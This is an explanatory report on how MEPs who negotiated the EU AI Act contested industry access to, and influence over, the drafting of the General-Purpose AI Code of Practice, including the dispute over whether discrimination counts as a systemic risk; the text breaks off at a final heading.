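# Members of the European Parliament on industry and civil society influence over the EU AI Act's implementation

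## The lawmakers, their monitoring group and the rules they watch

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages over several years. The Act bans a short list of practices and sets conditions for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants. It also puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and power products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. On many points the Act sets a duty without giving details, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, works out afterwards with the people it consults.

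Since 2024 a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs), most of whom negotiated the Act, has objected to how it is being implemented. Its leading voice is Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat. These MEPs argue that AI companies have too much say, and that the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, falls short of the law. The European Commission's March 2025 web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* called the drafting "inclusive and transparent". Industry groups largely found the Code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters too deferential to technology companies, according to *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

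### What the Act leaves for later

Several kinds of document add detail that the Act leaves out. The Commission writes guidelines on how it interprets the law's terms, including what counts as an "AI system" and which practices are banned. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, drew up a template for the summary of training data that model providers must publish. European standards bodies write harmonised standards, which are technical norms with legal weight. Article 56 tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, which turn model providers' duties into steps a company can follow.

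Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must still comply with the Act. In its call for participants, the AI Office (2024) described three ways to show compliance. A provider may rely on the Code. Once a harmonised standard exists and the AI Office finds it suitable, following that standard should give the provider a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators start from the assumption that it complies. A provider that uses neither can show compliance by "alternative adequate means". According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways.

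The finished Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern every provider of a general-purpose model, while the safety and security chapter concerns only the few whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 28 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

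The Code is voluntary and cannot lower what the Act requires, but if the regulator accepts it as proof of compliance, it determines in practice how much signatories have to do. A signatory may reasonably feel free to skip a risk that the law mentions but the Code treats as optional. That is why MEPs who had already got their positions into the Act went on to fight over the Code. EPRS (2025), Parliament's research service, describes the drafters' difficulty in mild terms, saying that providers, other businesses and civil society have "differing preferences" about the solutions the Code should promote.

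### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code. The AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, and the classification, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the selection criteria were expertise, experience, independence, and geographical and gender balance.

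The experts worked alongside a plenary of nearly 1,000 participants who had answered an open call and met its conditions: model providers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, rightsholders, academics and civil society organisations. Participants could comment on each draft in working group meetings or send written remarks within two weeks. Model providers, as the Code's main addressees, also met the chairs in separate workshops, which the European Commission had announced in the call. Member states followed the work through the AI Board, where their representatives coordinate how the Act is applied.

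| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office opens its call for participants |
| 30 September 2024 | First plenary, online |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| Mid-November 2024 | First draft, followed by working group meetings on 18–21 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with written comments due by 15 January 2025 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with written comments due by 30 March |
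| 10 July 2025 | Final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties on general-purpose models begin to apply |

The Code's tight schedule slipped. At the first plenary, the European Commission expected to present the final version in April 2025, but by March the target was May. The Code came out in July, a little over three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. The AI Office could not enforce those duties against new models until August 2026, and must wait until August 2027 for models already on the market.

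Parliament has almost no role in this procedure. The AI Office and the AI Board assess the finished Code, and the Commission may then approve it through an implementing act, a type of measure that member states oversee and Parliament cannot block. Parliament appears once on the Commission's timetable, on 11 December 2024, when it invited the AI Office and the chairs to a discussion.

### The negotiators

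Two MEPs led Parliament's work on the Act as co-rapporteurs, because two committees had both wanted the file. Benifei, who sits with the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), acted for the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian in the liberal group Renew Europe, acted for the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). The other political groups, and sometimes the same group in the other committee, appointed shadow rapporteurs to follow the negotiations. Four of them recur in the disputes over implementation:

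- Axel Voss, a German in the centre-right European People's Party (EPP)
- Svenja Hahn, a German in Renew Europe
- Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Greens/EFA group
- Sergey Lagodinsky, a German in the same group

The lawmakers did not all want the same law, so a complaint shared by Voss and the Greens is harder to attribute to one party's view of business.

Benifei was re-elected in 2024 and has continued to work on AI. Tudorache left Parliament when its term ended that July and moved to the Commission, which his former colleagues now criticise. According to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, he joined the staff of Stéphane Séjourné, a Commission executive vice-president, in 2024. The Commission lists him there as diplomatic adviser, with cloud and AI among his sectors. He also follows the portfolio of Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology,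 to whom the MEPs address their complaints.

His public remarks since then defend the Act in general terms. In September 2024 he discussed the law's timetable and the future of the AI Office on a podcast from CSIS, a Washington think tank, titled *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache*. An interview of May 2026, which Burcă reported in *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people*, is more relevant to industry influence. Asked why AI needed a law, Tudorache said that the EU "cannot rely solely on companies", and gave the example of terrorist propaganda on social media. He said the platforms all accepted the EU's request to agree to a voluntary code of conduct and made "beautiful promises", but were still not doing enough ten years later.

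That is an argument for binding rules over self-regulation. Tudorache did not apply it to the Code of Practice, though it could be used against a weak one. None of his known public statements addresses the balance between companies and civil society in the Act's implementation, and he did not sign the March 2025 letter in which seven MEPs protested to Virkkunen about the Code's third draft. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the seven as rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs for the Act.

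Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew Europe and a former member of the Irish parliament, entered the European Parliament in July 2024, after the negotiations on the Act had ended. In October his group chose him to co-chair Parliament's monitoring of the Act alongside Benifei. Two days before the choice became public, Bertuzzi (2024), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that Sophie Wilmès, a former Belgian prime minister, was "in pole position" for the role. McNamara has since become LIBE's rapporteur on the Commission's proposal to amend the Act.

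### A group that can ask but not decide

In the summer of 2024, before the Act was in force, IMCO and LIBE agreed to set up a joint working group. CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation* attributes the decision to concerns that the AI Office was not open enough about how it hired staff, and to doubts about the role of civil society in the implementation. Parliament already had similar groups for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, its two big laws on online platforms. An MLex report quoted in CAIDP's *European Parliament Sets Up Working Group to Oversee Implementation* said those groups were meant to monitor enforcement and keep up "pressure on the European Commission".

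The group first met on 24 October 2024, with the AI Office as its guest. Nearly a month after the first plenary, the law's own negotiators were still asking for the list of participants in the drafting of the Code. They also asked for a chance to give the chairs their views once the first draft was out. Benifei told Bertuzzi that missteps at this stage might be "disastrous" (*European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act's early days*, 2024).

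The monitoring group's members come from the two lead committees and from the committees for legal affairs, industry and culture. Several of them negotiated the Act. The group meets every month, and by April 2026 it had heard from the AI Office, the drafters of the Code, data protection authorities, standards bodies, civil society, industry and consumer representatives, according to McNamara's account in *Échange interparlementaire* (Keuten, 2026), a Belgian parliamentary report. In February 2026 the director of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, presented the Commission's proposal to amend the Act. A month later the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of AI, spoke about enforcement (Wiewiórowski, 2026, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*).

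Concern about the AI Office's staff has persisted, but by April 2026 Benifei was worried less about how the office chose its people than about whether it could get them at all. At a meeting with national parliamentarians that Keuten recorded, he said that public bodies were competing with private firms that offer very attractive conditions, and that recruitment rules should let public bodies hire the best people across the board, not only those with a strong sense of duty or a passion for ethics. He also said that by March only eight member states had named the authority to serve as their central contact point, though this had been required since August 2025.

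The working group can follow up on what it hears by putting questions to the Commission, which the EU treaties oblige to answer MEPs' formal questions. It cannot compel a company or an official to appear, so guests come by invitation. The co-chairs can also make public statements. In July 2025 they issued a joint statement that welcomed the final Code as a compromise but expressed fears about its implementation. They also report regularly to committee, and the European Parliament links to recordings of five such reports between January and May 2025, when the Code was taking its final form.

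The monitoring group cannot amend or veto the Code. Parliament as a whole can block delegated acts, which the Commission can use to update certain parts of the law, but the Code is not a delegated act. The group's influence therefore depends on its ability to cause embarrassment and on the Commission's need for Parliament's goodwill in other matters.

The group meets mostly in private, as Kroet noted of such groups in *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group*, though some discussion takes place in public during ordinary committee sessions. This is a little awkward for a body that exists partly to demand transparency. It also means the public knows the group's views mainly through its co-chairs and cannot tell how many members share a given complaint.

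### The first complaints

Benifei reported to IMCO on 12 December 2024, a day after the date set for the meeting with the Code's chairs and about a month after the first draft came out. According to Stieffatre's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*, Benifei wanted some measures clarified and strengthened, in particular the information that providers would have to share. He said this information should be good enough to let others assess whether a model is biased and whether it complies with data protection law. The group also found the method for dealing with systemic risk unclear. Its most concrete request was that the second draft should oblige providers to have an independent expert assess their systemic risks and the steps they take against them, rather than leaving providers to assess themselves.

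The second draft appeared one week later, which left little time to act on any of this. The European Commission said the chairs had focused on clarifications, missing detail and proportionality, for instance to the provider's size.

The Act's bans were to apply from 2 February 2025, but by late January the Commission had still not published its guidelines on what they covered. On 27 January, Benifei complained to IMCO that the drafting of these guidelines was "not transparent". He said that no draft of the latest version was available and that the Commission was paying too little attention to stakeholders' concerns about possible harm to individuals. Stieffatre reports in *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources* that a number of stakeholders also criticised the delay. The Commission published the guidelines on 4 February, two days after the bans began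 to apply.

The complaint that people had to obey a rule before the regulator had explained it is accurate, and it is the easiest of the early complaints to check. It does not apply to the Code, whose three drafts were all public and open to comment. The group's objections to the Code were about its substance and whom the chairs listened to.

On 17 February, Benifei reported to IMCO on the second draft of the Code. He still had "serious concerns", according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. His main concerns were how much providers would disclose about their training data and whether "downstream suppliers", the firms that build products on someone else's model, could get that information. These firms have their own duties under the Act, which they can hardly meet without knowing what went into the model. On this point, the MEPs and much of European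 business had similar interests, which conflicted with those of the largest model providers.

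## Did AI companies have too much say in writing the Code?

MEPs were complaining about access before the drafting of the Code began. In July 2024, shortly before the Act entered into force, a group that included Benifei wrote to the Commission. They understood that it would "initially involve only interested providers" of general-purpose models, according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). They feared that the companies dominating the market would "define concrete practices on their own terms", and asked the Commission to include other businesses, civil society and academics too.

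The Dutch technology site Computable, describing what appears to be the same letter, reported seven signatories from the left to the centre-right, including van Sparrentak. The signatories also wanted a place for companies further down the AI supply chain, so they were not simply siding against business.

Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, replied that participation would be based on an open call. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help*, reported the reply on 11 July and expected the call as early as the following week. The AI Office published the call on 30 July.

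The letter came before the open call, but the evidence does not show that it caused the call. The call included an application form, four working groups and a nine-month timetable, so if it was nearly ready on 11 July, the Commission had probably been planning it for some time. However, the word "initially" in the letter suggests a plan to involve providers first and others later, whereas the call admitted everyone at once. The letter may have changed that order, or it may only have led Breton to announce what his staff already intended.

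Providers still had their own channel for input before the first draft. MLex's *AI model providers quizzed ahead of EU code of practice's first draft* reports that companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI received questions about their best practices to help inform the draft. The European Commission said that the draft drew on a workshop for providers and on a public consultation, which received 427 submissions. The MEPs' fear therefore came true only in part, because providers were never the only ones consulted.

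### The questions of July 2025

A year later the MEPs had a narrower complaint, about the last weeks of drafting. At a final online plenary on 3 July 2025, participants saw a presentation of the key changes since the third draft. One was the deletion of provisions on public transparency, which the presenters said had no legal basis in the Act. The next day a group of authors, researchers and AI safety organisations asked the Commission to restore the provisions, in an open letter published as the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025).

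Benifei, McNamara, Voss, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak then sent the Commission written questions, which *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 9 July, the day before the Code came out. The five objected to "the last-minute removal of key areas" and to weaker provisions on risk. IAPP also quoted them asking how the Commission could consider due process safeguarded if Parliament "was not consulted on such significant changes", while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

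The MEPs wrote "reportedly" and did not claim to have proof. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) had made a similar allegation on 30 June in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, writing that a few leading US companies had been privileged through bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz retired from the Commission as a director in 2025 and may well have had good information. Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, a non-profit that signed the open letter four days later. Their article is an opinion piece and gives no source for the claim.

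If the allegation is true, it is the most serious of the complaints about access. The Commission had announced the provider workshops in advance, but not that providers would read the final text while the other participants saw a presentation. One innocent explanation is that companies needed to read the Code before deciding whether to sign it, and the Commission had planned for them to say at the closing plenary whether they might use it. But a company that sees the text early and can still refuse to sign is also in a good position to bargain over it.

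The complaint that the Commission did not consult Parliament is harder to defend. Parliament had no formal role, and some of these MEPs had already given Virkkunen their views in March. They did not get a chance to react to the changes made after the third draft, but neither did most of the participants.

Searches of Parliament's register turn up neither the questions nor a Commission answer. The nearest substitute is the European Commission's reply to the French Senate, which had sent its own opinion on the Code. The Commission told the senators that independent experts had written the Code as a compromise shaped by more than a thousand stakeholders, and that it had passed the Senate's opinion to those experts before they finished. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the Commission wrote the Code for industry, but the Commission did not say who saw the final draft.

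Benifei and McNamara endorsed the Code within a week of its publication, despite the "intense lobbying" noted in MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). Benifei used the complaint about industry influence as a reason for companies to sign, telling IAPP that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code.

### What Article 56 allows

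Article 56(3) of the AI Act treats providers and other stakeholders differently. The AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models, along with national authorities, "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations, industry, academics and other stakeholders "may support the process". Parliament, with Benifei as co-rapporteur, agreed to this wording.

The Act's wording helps the Commission's case considerably. Read literally, it would have let the AI Office draft the Code with providers and national authorities and turn to everyone else for occasional help, which is close to the plan the MEPs attacked in July 2024. The open call was generous by comparison. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that later signed the open letter on transparency, said the process "could be seen as a compromise" because it included civil society, which the Act did not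 require, and gave providers direct access.

Article 56(3) also puts "industry" in general alongside civil society. A bank or software firm that builds on another company's model has the same standing as a human rights group, and only the model providers rank higher. The MEPs who asked for downstream companies to have a place were therefore asking for more than the Act guaranteed those companies.

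Still, the Act's rule permits unequal roles without requiring them, and it does not cover showing a final draft to only one group. The MEPs can fairly hold the Commission to its own promise of an inclusive and transparent process, but they cannot say that the Act obliged it to treat everyone alike.

### Workshops for some, upvotes for others

The most detailed evidence on access comes from two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Their joint investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, came out in April 2025, before the Code was finished. It draws on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on lobby papers from Google and Microsoft. Phrases such as "Potemkin participation" show the groups' verdict, but their description of how the meetings worked is more useful because it is specific and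 some of it can be checked.

By their count, the AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations. Fifteen US companies made up almost half of those invited to the provider workshops, so a little over thirty were invited in total. Those invited could discuss the draft directly with the chairs and vice-chairs. The other 350 or so organisations took part in working groups and plenaries, where they submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for each other's questions. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though insiders said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments during a meeting. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said they could only react with emojis.

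Other participants could do more than upvote. They could apply for speaking slots, although the deadline sometimes fell before they had seen the document under discussion. Many also sent written comments. The chairs counted 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But these participants had no conversation in which they could hear the providers' objections and answer them. Written comments also took more effort for small organisations, since many had only one or two people following the whole process.

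Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest said the groups were told that only minor changes were still possible. The public transparency provisions were later deleted, which was more than a minor change.

The Commission also seems to have broken a promise to share workshop minutes. In its call for participants, it offered to make the workshops transparent, for instance by giving minutes to everyone in the plenary, but insiders told the campaigners they never received them. In December 2025 a researcher, Mateus Carvalho, requested participant lists and meeting summaries, in correspondence published on AsktheEU, a website for such requests. After the Commission described the documents it held, he asked for documents including five sets of workshop minutes. Some minutes therefore apparently exist, though it is unclear whether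 they cover the provider workshops. The Commission missed its extended deadline and then proposed limiting the request to 15 documents, before sending files in several batches.

The Commission rejected the campaigners' charge. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying that "No one received any 'structural favouring'" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's call, which promised providers dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". Regnier's reply would have been stronger if he had defended the extra channel as lawful and announced in advance instead of denying that it existed.

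The evidence that AI companies had greater influence is thinner than the evidence that they had better access, and access alone does not prove influence. In the campaigners' best example, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination from the mandatory list of risks to the optional one, and the drafters did so in the third draft. The match is striking, but the chairs may have had their own reasons for the change. Industry also did not get everything it wanted. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby, complained that the final Code was still too prescriptive and that its rules on copyright complaints had become worse. Meta, which was on the reported list for the workshops, did not sign the Code.

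### The case for listening to providers

The Commission defends the providers' role on the grounds that the Code is mainly addressed to them. They have to carry out the measures, and they know how they train and test their models. Few others can tell a drafter whether a safety test is feasible. The AI Office also required the chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the drafts, to be independent, which included having no financial interests.

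The other reason is that a voluntary code needs signatures, and the companies knew this. Meta's chief lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. The US government's mission to the EU also sent a letter against the Code. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the big providers' signatures, and that the drafters would therefore concede "enough to get them to sign".

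Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more bargaining power than it was using. It could approve the Code for the whole EU without the companies' signatures, and providers that refused to follow it would still have to prove their compliance another way. They make a good argument on this point but leave out the practical burden on the AI Office, which would have had to examine a different compliance method for each large provider that stayed out.

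The Commission's view of its own powers also made the drafting stage more important. An MEP complained that the Code seemed to exempt providers from some of the Act's duties to record energy use. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. If that is right, anyone who wanted a sentence changed had to persuade the chairs before they finished the Code.

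Industry also complained about access. Euronews (2024) reported that in August 2024 companies and associations asked for at least two more weeks in the public consultation so that the wider industry could contribute. At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google said that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Providers did make up less than a tenth of the organisations admitted, but that count is a poor measure of influence when one group also meets the drafters separately. An anonymous source at a non-profit said that big technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined.

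Other industry objections were about the text more than about who was heard. Twelve digital associations called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Some complaints applied to both business and civil society. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes observers who praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. Those barriers would affect a small software company about as much as a small charity.

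### The consultants

The AI Office also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help run the process. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found commercial ties between these contractors and large technology companies. Wavestone had announced in 2023 that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt the Copilot assistant, and it received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working for the AI Office. Earlier reporting had said that none of Wavestone's clients provided general-purpose models. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

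Whether this matters depends on what the consultants did. Insiders said the consultants mostly did organisational work, such as preparing meetings and collecting questions, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. Handling the comments is more sensitive, because they were the main way for everyone outside the provider workshops to give input. There is no evidence that anyone slanted a summary. Wavestone declined to say which tasks it did, citing its customers' privacy.

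Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has co-written a report on conflicts of interest for Parliament, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. He considered the arrangement "not illegal" but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. But in June 2025 the campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the Commission should have rejected bidders with a vested commercial interest, Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. They also said the Commission had not responded to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). No outcome of the complaint is publicly known.

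### The signatories' taskforce

Providers have kept a separate channel to the AI Office since the Code came out. According to the European Commission, the Code's signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most signatories have joined. Members exchange views on how to carry out the Code's commitments and may comment on guidance documents, though the AI Office is still supposed to hold its formal public consultations. The taskforce may also seek outsiders' views, but civil society groups, rightsholders and downstream companies that have not signed the Code are not members.

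A regulator has good reasons to meet the companies it supervises, and this arrangement is more open than private meetings with each company would be. The AI Office has published the rules of procedure and a list of members, and has promised to register the meetings. The rules require only one meeting a year, but the taskforce held its fourth on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The agenda covered safety and copyright, two of the subjects on which authors and civil society groups had fought hardest during the drafting.

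## Did the Code weaken what the law requires?

On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the Code's third draft came out, eight of the AI Act's negotiators wrote to Virkkunen, protesting that the draft turned legal duties into options. Five were sitting MEPs: Benifei, Voss, Hahn, van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky. Two were former MEPs who had been shadow rapporteurs, Deirdre Clune of the EPP and Petar Vitanov of the S&D. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had negotiated for the Council, which represents member states' governments, during Spain's presidency. Her signature made it harder to dismiss the letter as only Parliament's account of the deal, though she could not speak for all 27 governments.

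The letter is about the draft's content and does not allege that companies had privileged access. Press coverage made this less clear. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that the MEPs criticised the draft for favouring large technology companies. Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, published the letter in full but began with US lobbying. Benifei himself made that link when he told Meyer that there was pressure from the United States and that it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration.

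### The argument in four steps

1. The Act counts harm to fundamental rights and democracy as systemic risk. The signatories cited the definition in Article 3(65), which mentions fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". They also cited recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which mentions democratic processes, disinformation and harmful bias.
2. Once a model falls into the systemic-risk class, its provider must assess and mitigate every systemic risk the model poses. This duty is in Article 55.
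3. The third draft made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary.
4. A code of practice may not narrow what the lawmakers agreed. The signatories cited rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that the essential rules on a subject belong in the legislation itself.

The description of the draft is accurate. Meyer found that the third draft listed risks to democratic processes and to rights such as non-discrimination only "for potential consideration". In their own summary, the drafters called them risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

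The appeal to the Court's rulings is weaker, because they concern powers that lawmakers delegate to another institution, whereas the Code is voluntary and does not change the Act. Under the third draft, published by the European Commission, following the Code was not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and a gap in the Code did not release signatories from assessing systemic risks. The letter's point is stronger in practice, because an accepted code largely determines what signatories do.

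The drafters had seen part of this problem. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) wrote that systemic risk must mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, so they thought the list of risks might belong in AI Office guidelines instead.

### The words the letter left out

The letter quoted the list of harms in Article 3(65)'s definition of systemic risk, but not the words requiring the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the full definition, the risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain" and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public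 health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

On a narrow reading, those words cover only risks caused by high-impact capabilities, which excludes most discrimination. A fairly weak model can rank job applicants unfairly, so that risk is not specific to the most advanced models. Helping an amateur make a biological weapon fits the narrow reading better. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the third draft relied on this reading, which the group rejected.

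The signatories replied that the drafters had confused two steps. The first determines which models fall into the systemic-risk class. A model qualifies through its capabilities, which the Act presumes are high enough if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or because the Commission designates it, for instance for its reach. In the second step, the provider assesses what harm the model might do, and the signatories argued that nothing in the Act narrows the risks further at that stage. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, under which a very large platform must assess a set list of risks once it has been designated.

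This explains how designation works, but the words "specific to" in Article 3(65) remain a difficulty because they define the risk, not the model. Other parts of the Act favour the MEPs. Recital 110 mentions discrimination, and designating a model for its reach would make little sense if only risks from exceptional capability counted. "Specific to" might also cover a risk that capability makes much larger. Bias, for example, can occur in a weak model but could do more harm in a capable one, which may end up inside thousands of hiring and lending systems.

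The signatories therefore overstated their case when they called the agreement crystal clear. Their objection to the third draft was better founded, because the draft let providers ignore a category of harm that the definition mentions. Even under the narrow reading, a provider must check whether a particular risk to fundamental rights qualifies.

### Large-scale discrimination, from draft to draft

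The Code's first draft, from November 2024, required signatories to base their risk assessment on a list that included large-scale discrimination, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*. CDT (2024) found even this entry too narrow. It argued that the qualifier "large-scale" could lead signatories to neglect discrimination against small minorities, and that limiting the entry to "illegal" discrimination was risky because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to general-purpose AI models.

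In the second draft, "large-scale, illegal discrimination" was one of five risks that signatories committed to treating as systemic. Oliver and colleagues gave the example of a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to many products built on it. They also published the considerations they had used to choose the five, including that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters were therefore already using that wording in December 2024, when they kept discrimination on the compulsory list. Anyone who says that Article 3(65) forced its removal three months later has to explain why the drafters kept it then. One possible explanation is that the draft traced discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies, rather than its capabilities.

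Some later accounts date the change too early. Torchio and Goodger (2025) compared all four versions for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. Their paper, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, states that the second draft labelled large-scale discrimination optional. That draft did introduce a second tier of "additional risks", including privacy infringements, but only the third draft moved discrimination into it, as Google and Microsoft had asked.

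The final Code dropped the optional list and put a procedure in its place. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specify four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For everything else, a signatory lists risks that its model could pose, drawing on examples that include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. It then analyses each and decides which are systemic. In that analysis, an "essential characteristic" of a systemic risk is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

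A signatory must therefore consider discrimination but may conclude that it is not a systemic risk. It must record such key decisions and show the record to the AI Office on request. This is stricter than the third draft but looser than the first two. The Code protects democracy somewhat better, since its compulsory entry on manipulation covers persuasion that could undermine democratic processes.

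Torchio and Goodger welcomed the end of the two tiers, but a milder distinction remains between the four specified risks and all the others. They want the next review of the Code, due by 2027, to strengthen the treatment of discrimination. If the MEPs' reading of the disputed words is right, the final text falls short of the Act, because it still lets a provider set aside a risk that the law obliges it to assess. On the narrow reading, the Code applies the definition faithfully.

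### What providers must publish

The second draft required signatories to publish, with sensitive parts removed, the safety framework describing how they manage systemic risk and the report on how they had applied it to a given model. The third draft required publication only where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The drafters wrote that this would "better align with the AI Act", though they also noted that publishing such documents was already common in the industry.

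Participants at the July plenary had heard that the public transparency provisions were gone, but the final Code contains a measure called "Public transparency". Either the drafters restored it after the protests or they had never meant to delete all of it. The measure is weaker than the third draft's version in two ways. Signatories may withhold sensitive commercial information without weighing it against the benefit to society, and they need not publish a report on a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. For other models, publishing a summary of the report is enough.

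The legal case for this complaint is weaker than for the one about discrimination. Article 55 obliges providers to assess and mitigate risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it does not expressly oblige them to publish their assessments. The drafters could reasonably doubt that they had a legal basis for a general duty to publish. The loss matters more to researchers and journalists, who cannot demand the unredacted documents the AI Office receives.

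Whistleblower protections also became weaker. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. In the final Code, non-retaliation is one item in an "and/or" list under the measure on a healthy risk culture, and a recital refers to the existing EU whistleblower directive.

### The drafters' reply and the industry's complaint

Benifei and other negotiators met the AI Office's experts on the day they sent the letter, and he came away thinking that "there is space for improvement". Two days later, Marietje Schaake, a former MEP who chaired one of the working groups, told Meyer that she had noted the letter's suggestions and looked forward to working on the final version. The Commission reserved its position until it saw the final draft. The drafters then dropped the third draft's optional list, which suggests that the letter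 helped, although civil society groups had been pressing the same point.

Industry compared the final Code with the Act and reached the opposite conclusion. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) stated that key measures "still go beyond the AI Act's agreed scope and objectives". Its example from the safety chapter was the requirement that signatories have independent outsiders test a model, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or they cannot find qualified evaluators after a proper search. On copyright, CCIA Europe objected to requirements for search engines and to what it called vague processes for developing new ways for rightsholders to opt out.

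CCIA Europe has a point about evaluation, because Recital 114 of the Act allows "internal or independent external testing" and the Code largely removes that choice. Benifei had asked for independent assessment in December 2024, so here the MEPs obtained something the Act did not clearly guarantee. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025), the Code is meant to help providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". That stated purpose does not prove that every measure stays within the Act. But companies can decline to sign and show compliance another way if they find a measure excessive, an option the public lacks when it finds a measure too weak.

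### A compromise, one week after the questions

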